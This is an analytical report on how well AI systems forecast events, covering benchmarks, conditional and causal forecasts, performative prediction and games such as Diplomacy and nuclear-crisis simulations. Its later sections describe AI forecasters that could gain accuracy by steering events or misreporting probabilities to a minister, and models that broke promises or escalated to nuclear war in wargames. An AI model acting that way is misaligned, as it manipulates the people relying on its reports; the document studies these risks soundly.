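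Alexander estimates what these scores would mean for events that happen after a prediction market gives them a 50% chance. The AI system's average forecast for these events would be 54% at the lower limit and 62% at the higher one. These averages can involve large disagreements with the market, though he thinks readers may find them disappointing. A calibrated forecaster who averages 54% on the events that happen could give 64% to half of all the questions the market puts at 50%, and 36% to the other half. An average of 62% would mean forecasts of roughly 75% and 25%. The expected Brier score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

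Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. Dan Schwarz, the head of FutureSearch, also thinks there is a lot of room to improve on them, though he concedes that he can't prove it. In an interview published in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said that human superforecasters tend to believe they are already near the best possible. Both sides have a commercial interest, since he sells AI forecasts and they sell human ones.

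Forecasts about AI may be the clearest sign that today's best forecasters could still be more accurate. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss could be bad luck, but forecasters who keep missing in the same direction could reduce their errors just by raising their estimates. Some experts dispute this pattern, and even if it exists, AI may be an unusual subject.

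### Signs of a plateau

The results so far fit either a plateau or steady improvement. Wilson reports that the change in the bot team's score between spring and summer 2026 was far from significant (p = 0.784). In July, Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 on the Metaculus scale and the pros at 36, with AI models gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continues, the best systems will reach about 42 in July 2027 and 53 in July 2028. Scores that stayed in the high 30s until then would be good evidence of a plateau. But on this trend, the best systems would not reach even the lowest of Alexander's guesses at the limit within two years, so his proposed test may show that AI forecasts better than people but not how much better it could become.

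A plateau would also be harder to interpret than a rise. Scores could level off because developers had run out of useful training questions, or because professional forecasters were improving with AI's help. If new models kept getting better at research and mathematics but not at forecasting, and extra computing power also stopped improving forecasts, a limit on how predictable the events are would become a more likely explanation.

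Disagreement between forecasters gives another test, which works even when neither is winning. For any two forecasts *q*₁ and *q*₂,

Brier score of their average = average of their Brier scores − (*q*₁ − *q*₂)² ÷ 4.

If the pros and the bots have equal scores but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging them will improve the score by 0.01 however the events turn out. Neither group can therefore have reached the best score possible with their combined information. If they agree on nearly everything, they may have reached it, but they may also be copying the same market prices. To rule that out, researchers would have to run the test on forecasters who hadn't seen those prices.

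It would also help to report results separately for rare events, for questions on which market forecasts are uncertain, and for different time horizons, which Good Judgment's proposed contest would cover.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way to measure the floor directly in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs, which gives them a good estimate of *p*. They can then calculate how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable. The result will show how close AI comes to the floor in Freeciv, but the gap may be very different in real politics, which can't be replayed.

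Whether people can still improve on AI forecasts also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They say that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. If trained teams with AI keep forecasting better than AI alone, forecasting will still differ from chess in this respect. But a leading AI forecaster is much more than the "simple automated tools" in their prediction, so a fair test also needs teams that work without one.

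## Does skill on short, clear questions carry over to strategy?

Skill on short, clear questions probably carries over to strategy only in part. The best AI systems and the best people perform about equally well on tournament questions, but those questions leave out much of what a strategist must judge. In the few tests of harder questions, which mostly used general language models without search tools, the models made some large errors.

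Tournament questions are a narrow sample, partly because organisers need answers soon. Metaculus settles most of its contest questions within a season, while the effects of a decision to build a fleet or join an alliance unfold over decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. They earned their reputations on questions that resolved quickly, and hardly anyone has a scored record over 20 years.

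Organisers of forecasting tournaments also need questions with clear answers. They can settle whether two navies exchange fire by December 31, but not whether deterrence is weakening, which may be what a minister wants to know. Because someone else chooses the questions, a good score doesn't show that a forecaster can work out which questions to ask.

Even on suitable questions, winning a contest can be a poor sign of judgment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which a hidden coin is flipped first. Every later coin in the contest has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a one-third chance if it landed tails. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should give each later coin a 50% chance of heads, which earns a log score of −0.69 per flip, where higher is better. A gambler who always says 67% averages −0.64 if the hidden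 coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails, which is worse overall at −0.75. But if a second gambler always says 33%, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the 50% forecaster over a long contest.

Political questions often depend on a shared factor, such as whether a ceasefire holds, so the winner of one forecasting season may simply have guessed right about the war.

### "If" and "because"

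The RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that governments have made little use of forecasts. One reason they give is that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how likely the event would be under each policy.

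A correct conditional forecast can still give bad advice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak. Voters blame the government, so opposition party A has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. A recession follows in 40% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. These are the joint probabilities:

| Economy and winner | Recession | No recession | Chance of recession in this case |
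|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, A wins | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Weak, B wins | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| Strong, A wins | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Strong, B wins | 4% | 36% | 10% |
| **All cases where A wins** | 17% | 33% | 34% |
| **All cases where B wins** | 8% | 42% | 16% |

The chance of a recession is 34% if A wins and 16% if B wins, but A's victory does nothing to cause one. It is just a sign that the economy was weak, so a voter who chose B because of these forecasts would not make a recession less likely.

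To get the causal forecast, we keep the chance of a weak economy at 50% whoever wins, so the chance of a recession is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% under either party. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(recession | A wins) and the causal one as P(recession | do(A wins)), where "do" means someone sets the result from outside.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. A real case might need ten background facts instead of one, which makes 1,024 combinations if each is yes or no. People can't realistically estimate that many, but an AI system can for slightly more money. At least one company is trying something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

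The method depends on choosing the right background facts. A forecaster who leaves out the weak economy will get the misleading 34% again. Including too many facts can also mislead. If A's victory damaged the economy by frightening investors, comparing only cases with the same fall in investment would hide that damage.

AI systems also have to get the conditional forecasts right. The systems that did badly on conditional questions in the institute's test about a year ago didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but wouldn't guess whether today's systems are better or worse than an average intelligent person at such questions. The institute is working on a new test. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

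### Replaying a game

Researchers can check forecasts of what might have been by replaying a computer game, which they cannot do with history. In 2017 IARPA proposed scoring such forecasts by rerunning simulated worlds, with forecasters reading reports on computer-played games of Civilization. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) applied the idea in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, the Civilization-like game that the institute also uses to measure irreducible error. In first trials, meant only as demonstrations, they copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and played on. Because the change came from outside the game, no hidden factor could mislead the forecaster as the weak economy does in the election example.

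In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, which tested 24 language models. For the conditional questions, the researchers played eight Freeciv games to turn 60, then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times. A model read a report on the game and estimated the probability of an outcome. It was then given one fact about what happened later and answered the same question again. The correct second answer was how often the outcome occurred in the replays where that fact was true.

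| Forecast | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average model after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability without the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, models adjusted it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it, and on average their second answers were no better than their first. They did worst on 56 cases in which the fact was mechanically tied to the same quantity as the question. In the other 344, the fact helped slightly, reducing the average squared error by 0.006.

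Most of the error was present before the models were given the new fact. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, so misuse of the fact can't explain most of the 0.119. The main problem was that the models didn't know how Freeciv games tend to develop. The base-rate forecast had an advantage because it drew on the results of other games, which the models never saw. The models also had little or no time to reason, so the results are weak evidence of what the best specialised forecasters could do.

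The same study tested causal forecasts in an epidemic simulator. Models read about an outbreak among 5,000 people and forecast the number of new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of those people were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable ones generally did best. The average model's avoidable error was about a quarter as large as that forecast's. But when forecasting the outbreak without vaccination, only seven of 24 models did better than standard epidemic equations using the same report. For problems like this, a ministry should probably have its AI system run the equations.

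These results are encouraging, but they cover an easy kind of causal question. The prompt includes the planned vaccination and its date, and how vaccines work is well known. In the election example, a forecaster has to notice, without being told to look, that the weak economy affects both the vote and the recession. Doing well in the simulator doesn't show that an AI system can find such factors in news reports.

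Alexander points out that forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Civilization, but says the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. That is plausible but untested. The study also doesn't compare the models with superforecasters, and because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, it can't test forecasts about adaptive or deceptive opponents.

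### A war in progress

A crisis combines many of these difficulties, because each government's next move depends on what the others do. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied how five language models followed the war between Iran, Israel and the United States that began in late February 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised what happened.

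The researchers picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, such as the first strikes on Iran and the halt in Qatar's gas production. For each, they gave the models news articles published up to then, from a pool that grew from 158 to 1,787. They asked 42 questions whose answers they could check, and five broad ones, such as how the war would end, which they didn't score.

On February 27, the day before the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American military build-up had become so large that the US could hardly back down. GPT-5.4 had the same articles but gave more weight to reported progress in talks in Geneva, and concluded that President Trump seemed to want leverage more than war. Both arguments were reasonable, and many human analysts would have made one or the other. Claude scored 0.81 on that day's three questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63.

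These scores are 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72 overall. They did best on economic questions (0.79), such as how the attacks would affect gas prices, and worst on political signals and on whether the war would spread (both 0.67). On March 3, when nine countries were already involved, all the models predicted that the war would probably spread further. Their average score on the three questions for that date was 0.55, and Claude's was 0.35.

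Li and colleagues conclude that the models reason better about economic and material constraints than about ambiguous politics. That may be true, but the economic questions may also have been easier. One was whether attacks on a refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile, which few people would doubt. There is no human score or base rate for comparison.

The scoring rule is also a problem because it doesn't square the gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so it rewards exaggerated confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident models may look better than they are, and treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning. They also warn that some events that hadn't happened by their cutoff might still happen.

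One published answer also casts some doubt on the controls. Claude's answer for February 28 discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3. Either later news got into the articles or the quotation has the wrong date.

The models' forecasts about the end of the war changed as it went on. Around the first strikes, Claude forecast that intense fighting would lead to the outline of a ceasefire within two to eight weeks. By March 6, its forecast was a formal framework in six to 12 weeks. It makes sense to revise a forecast when a war widens, but the study can't show how reliable such revisions are, because it covers one war over eight days and its 42 questions overlap heavily.

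### When the trend breaks

Strategists care about turning points, such as when a currency stops collapsing. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models can be worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and then reverse. They asked 29 models for a range of values instead of a single probability, including a figure that the outcome should have a 10% chance of exceeding.

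The table gives the correlation between a model's general capability and the accuracy of its forecasts. A negative number means more capable models did worse.

| What the models forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
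| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations, 1 to 4 years ahead | −0.59 |
| Simulated epidemics that peak and decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth followed by a crash | +0.61 |

The last two rows help explain the pattern. More capable models did better when a crash followed steady growth, so crashes alone didn't make them do worse. They did worse when growth had been accelerating, because they extrapolated the acceleration, which pushed the top of their range far too high when growth stopped.

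Naming the country and start date in the prompt helped in some cases. It raised the Covid correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and ended up about seven million times too high.

A yes-or-no question would have hidden most of this error. Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance that prices will double, and prices don't double. Both get a Brier score of 0.09, even if one thought prices might triple and the other that they might rise a millionfold. Merrill and colleagues used a score that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalises the second forecaster far more. When they scored models' yes-or-no forecasts on the same Freeciv games, the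 more capable models did better (+0.45). The size of the error matters a great deal to a finance ministry deciding how much money to print or borrow.

But the researchers chose the housing, Covid and hyperinflation cases because they knew the trends had broken. Extending a trend will fail in such cases, even if it usually works. The measles data are better evidence because they cover all 35 usable seasons from 1928 to 1962, including mild ones. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect. In most tests the models saw only unlabelled numbers and did little reasoning, which is not how an analyst would use them. No human forecasters took part, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better.

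More recent results from the same institute partly conflict with this. In the November Freeciv study, more capable models gave better range forecasts at every time horizon, and models usually set the top of their range too low. At 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded a figure that at most 25% should have exceeded. Lee and colleagues found the same error in the measles data. Both findings could be true if models are usually a little too low and occasionally far too high, since a few enormous errors can dominate an average. The later study also tested newer models. For now, it seems safer to conclude that AI systems give unreliable ranges for quantities that change quickly than that greater capability makes their forecasts worse.

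### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake about AI and underestimated a fast trend. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which soon looked far too low. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

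Even one miss like this is some evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Suppose AI events that forecasters call 5% likely actually happen either 5% or 25% of the time, and we initially give each possibility a 50% chance. After one such event happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the 25% rate is correct to 83%. More misses in the same direction would soon make that nearly certain, provided nobody selected them for being misses. Alexander cites Ben Todd's long list of other failures. To judge that list fairly, we would also need to count the predictions of rapid progress that forecasters rightly doubted.

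Experts' long-range estimates have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The 69-year gap between the two medians seems too long to be explained by the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. Changing only the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Few forecasts about advanced AI have resolved, so forecasters have few outcomes to calibrate against.

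The failure matters for strategy because human and AI forecasters shared it, and averaging their forecasts won't remove a shared error. Looking up how often something has happened before is usually good practice, but it is a poor guide to events with no precedent, such as the first time AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The hyperinflation forecasts failed because models expected a trend to continue for too long, while the forecasts about AI failed because forecasters didn't extend a trend far enough. A strategist needs to know which trends will continue, and a good average score on short questions doesn't show that a forecaster can identify them.

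### Acting out the future

If no past case is similar enough to give a base rate, an AI system can try simulating the situation. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how such a tool might work. The user describes a situation and a possible action, such as imposing sanctions. The system identifies and researches the main actors, then simulates events step by step. At each step, language models generate each actor's decisions and a "game master" model determines the results. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred, where the runs diverged, and which small changes made a large difference.

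Forethought, which studies how society might handle advanced AI, thinks a basic simulation is already feasible. Building a trustworthy one is much harder. Nobody can fully check a simulation of 2030 until 2030. Developers can test simulations on past crises, but the training data of a model playing Khrushchev in 1962 will include how the missile crisis ended, unless that data stops earlier. They can also compare the results with experts' opinions, but the experts may be wrong too. Forethought concedes that none of these checks can fully distinguish a simulation that captures how events work from one that only produces coherent stories.

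Running a simulation more times doesn't correct errors in how it works. Freeciv replays use the same rules as the game being forecast, so if a civilisation falls in 300 of 1,000 replays, its chance of falling is about 30%. When models act out a political crisis, the share of runs that end in war shows only how often the models produce that outcome, which may differ from the real chance of war. A game master that is too inclined towards escalation will bias every run in the same direction.

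A coherent story is weak evidence for a forecast because language models can write a convincing one about almost any outcome. On February 27, one model gave a good account of why the US would strike Iran, and another gave a good account of why it might prefer a deal. If a model can write an equally good story whether or not an event is going to happen, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's forecast. Added detail may make a story more persuasive, but it also makes it less likely to come true in full. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of doing so.

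Simulations make some predictions that can be checked soon, such as how a ministry will respond within a week. Scoring those would show whether the models represent the actors accurately, although a simulation could get the first week right and still go wrong over several years.

An untested simulation may still help forecasters find possibilities they would otherwise miss. The agent that overlooked the COP30 summit when forecasting Brazil's recycling bill might have thought of it if it had played the Brazilian government for a month. Military planners already use scenarios this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that these planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI similarly. But planners still need at least a rough probability for each scenario to decide how much to spend on it, and counting the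 simulated runs in which it occurs is a poor way to estimate that.

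## What happens when the people being forecast react, hide or deceive?

A political forecast can change what happens, whereas forecasting a storm doesn't affect the storm. A warning that a bank may fail can be self-fulfilling, because it can make depositors withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A warning of heavy traffic can be self-defeating if it sends drivers to other roads. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

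Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast may win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for whoever is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. Their result also applies to probabilities. If the chance of an outcome is a continuous function *f*(*q*) of the announced forecast *q*, at least one announcement is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. This is because the difference *f*(*q*) − *q* can't be negative when *q* is 0 or positive when *q* is 1, so it must be zero for some *q* from 0 to 1.

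Suppose a respected forecaster announces the chance *q* that a prime minister will lose office this year, and his allies desert him faster the higher the number is. His actual chance of losing office is

*f*(*q*) = 0.1 + 0.7*q*.

If she announces 10%, the chance becomes 17%. If she corrects her forecast to 17%, it becomes about 22%. The forecast that equals the chance it produces solves *q* = 0.1 + 0.7*q*, so *q* is one third.

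These corrections would eventually bring her close to a third, but the theorem doesn't require them to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), correcting the philosopher Roger Buck, who thought it did. If drivers avoid a road so strongly that *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, a 20% forecast of a jam produces an 80% chance of one, and an 80% forecast produces a 20% chance. The corrections never settle, even though a forecast of 50% would be right.

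To find the right number, though, the forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this means knowing how far they believe her, too. If the prime minister's allies respond only half as strongly, so that *f*(*q*) = 0.1 + 0.35*q*, the self-consistent forecast is about 15%. If she then announced a chance of one third, the actual chance would be only about 22%.

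If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct once they have reacted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens, so any forecast above 50% is too high and any other forecast is too low. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

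Boeken and colleagues' remedy is a conditional forecast, which predicts a large outbreak without distancing and none with it. Both parts stay true whatever the government decides. This works only if the forecast affects the outbreak solely through the government's decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home by choice, it still changes the outcome.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can learn to make calibrated forecasts however people react, provided it can randomise its announcements. In the Covid example, it could announce slightly under 50% half the time and slightly over 50% the other half. Outbreaks would then follow about half of these forecasts, as announced, but the forecasts wouldn't help predict which places would have one. Perdomo shows that this can happen in general, so good calibration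 is weaker evidence of understanding when forecasts affect outcomes. The algorithm also needs many similar cases to learn from, which foreign ministries, unlike hospitals, mostly lack.

### How much do people react?

Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings differ on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are in elections. If both operate at once, they may partly cancel out.

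People may react to an AI forecast even without knowing what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran experiments with 1,305 people, most of whom chose between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned a dollar more. In one study, the supposed AI wasn't predicting anything, but 41% of people gave up the dollar when they thought it had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box.

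In another study, people played five rounds against an "AI" that always made the same prediction. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the increase came from people who were always predicted to take both boxes. They kept finding the second box empty, so many of them probably learned to take the certain dollar. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI when people read about imaginary situations such as a job interview. The experiments show that some people treat an unproven AI as if it could predict their choices, but politicians with far more at stake may behave differently.

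### When accuracy rewards influence

Machine-learning researchers have studied these effects since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says it occurs when making a prediction can change reality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can therefore be accurate either by learning what is likely to happen or by steering events towards something easier to predict. In Harford's article on AI forecasting, the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

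The Brier score normally rewards honesty because the forecast doesn't affect the chance of the event, but this forecast affects the prime minister's chance of losing office. If the forecaster announces the self-consistent one third, her expected score is 0.222. If she announces 0%, his allies calm down, his chance of losing office falls to 10%, and her expected score is 0.10. Lower scores are better, so she does better by announcing a number she knows is wrong.

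A bank run has more than one self-consistent forecast, because each depositor wants to withdraw if the others do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. Moving theirs to 5%, 50% and 95% gives

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.05)(*q* − 0.5)(*q* − 0.95).

| Announced chance of a run | Chance that results | Expected Brier score |
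|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.048 |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0.036 |

The forecasts in the three middle rows are all honest, but a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will avoid 50%, because nobody can predict a coin flip well. She can do better still by exaggerating to 0% or 100%. The score gives her no reason to prefer a healthy bank to a ruined one. If the upper self-consistent forecast were 97% instead of 95%, it would score 0.029, and a forecaster choosing among the honest announcements would pick the one that causes the panic.

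Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be close to honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simpler set of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

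It may be easier to change the training. Developers can collect the outcomes that followed the system's previous forecasts, train it to match them, release the new version and repeat. Those outcomes have already happened, so the training doesn't reward the system for influencing them. In the prime minister's case, its forecasts would go from 10% to 17% to 22% and on towards a third. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the one the system reaches depends on where training starts.

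Today's AI forecasters learn mostly from questions about past events, which they can't influence, so their training gives them little direct reason to steer events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways they could still end up doing so. A system might search for whichever forecast has the best expected score, or customers might keep choosing systems that happen to make their own forecasts come true. These papers rely on theory and toy simulations, so they don't show that any deployed forecaster does this. But an AI forecaster that earns more trust will have more influence, and its record from when few people acted on its forecasts will become a weaker guide to its future performance.

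Conditional forecasts don't fully solve the problem, because decision-makers use them to choose what to do. In an example adapted from Hudson, a minister who wants a ceasefire can choose talks, which have a 50% chance of producing one, or sanctions, which have a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the minister chooses talks and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that talks have only a 20% chance, the minister chooses sanctions, so the false claim is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.1875 (lower is better).

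Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Steering the minister to a more predictable policy then helps them all equally, so none of them gains. His main proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't, and checking their honesty is a separate problem.

### Hiding and faking

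Opponents have reasons to make forecasts fail. Suppose an army planning an attack moves tanks to the border 80% of the time, and an army with no such plan does so 10% of the time. Seeing tanks multiplies the odds of an attack by eight, so a forecaster who started at 20% should go to 67%. If the opponent often bluffs, so that tanks appear in 40% of the cases without an attack, the odds only double and the forecast should be 33%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the bluffing will still say 67%. Concealment can also make the evidence worthless. If the opponent hides its tanks so well that they are visible before only 10% of attacks, and they still appear in 10% of the cases without an attack, a forecaster who sees tanks should stay at 20%.

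A forecaster who knows how often an opponent bluffs is never worse off for seeing his tanks, because she can ignore them. But it is hard to know how often he bluffs, because he can change his habits once she has learned them.

Reading more sources helps an AI system detect some kinds of deception. To fake an attack convincingly, an opponent may also have to fake fuel purchases, cancelled leave and hospital preparations, and an AI system can check more of these than a human analyst can. But a thousand articles that repeat one planted story are a single piece of evidence, and a system that counts them separately will become overconfident. Brenner, the former counterintelligence official, warns that AI is making the problem worse by producing false information in bulk.

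Decision-makers sometimes reject the evidence they have. Brenner gives the example of Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. An AI forecaster might have judged that evidence better, but it would still have had to convince him.

Brenner also cites Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. AI forecasters could give attackers a new way to exploit this. An attacker with a copy of the defender's system could run it on dozens of plans and pick the one it rates least likely. Suppose the system gives each of 20 surprise moves a 1% chance. Even if these figures are right for opponents who can't see them, they could be far too low for an opponent who looks for the moves with the lowest figures. A government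 that buys the same commercial forecaster as its rivals should probably worry about this.

### Why randomness limits prediction

The defender can expect the attacker to choose an unlikely plan, the attacker can expect that too, and so on. Game theory ends this regress with a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with carefully set probabilities. Suppose the attacker can use a northern or a southern pass and the defender can guard only one. The table shows what the attacker gains and the defender loses.

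| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes north | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker goes south | 1 | 0 |

The north is worth more, but an attacker who always goes there will always meet the defender. His best strategy is to go north one third of the time and south two thirds. If the defender guards the north, she loses the south, worth 1, two thirds of the time, for an average loss of 2/3. If she guards the south, she loses the north, worth 2, one third of the time, for the same average loss.

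The best possible forecast is therefore a 67% chance of an attack in the south, but it doesn't help the defender, because she loses the same amount either way. Even a superintelligent forecaster that understood the attacker perfectly would have an expected Brier score of 0.222, an irreducible error that the attacker created on purpose.

A better predictor can gain only when the opponent departs from the best mix. If the bigger prize tempts the attacker to go north half the time, the defender can guard the north and cut her average loss from 2/3 to 1/2. Real people probably depart from the best mix often, since they find it hard to be random and have habits they don't notice. So AI may gain a good deal against careless opponents but very little against those who choose by rolling dice.

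The limit also disappears if the forecaster can observe a random choice before it is carried out. An army takes days or weeks to move, and satellites or spies may reveal which pass it has chosen. Leaders also often want to be predictable. A government that has promised to defend an ally wants its enemies to forecast its response correctly.

### Diplomacy

Researchers have tested AI on some of these problems with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory. The players negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises, so a good player has to judge which allies are about to betray her.

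In 2022 Meta's system Cicero reached a human level at the full game of Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes it as combining a language model for conversation with a strategic reasoning system. Across 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average.

Negotiation was harder for general language models. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1, otherwise a strong planner, won much less territory when players could negotiate than when they couldn't, but DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. After betrayals, models often kept communicating in the same simple ways instead of changing their plans.

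*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy. Even small models could finish games without special training, and larger ones generally played better. Models broke promises more often to their neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. This suggests that the betrayals served the models' interests and weren't just confusion. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their weaknesses are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now.

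### Simulated nuclear crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that could have been used to predict it.

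*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also recorded each model's forecasts of its opponent's moves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender (−95) to full nuclear war (1,000), but the models were given only descriptions, not the numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

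| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 points |

An opponent who mostly repeats itself is easy to predict, which helps explain why the average error was only 85 points on a scale of more than 1,000. The large errors came when accurate prediction mattered. Claude kept its word on 84% of its low-level actions, then went further than it had announced on 70% of its mid-level ones. Its opponents could see this in their records and still failed to adjust.

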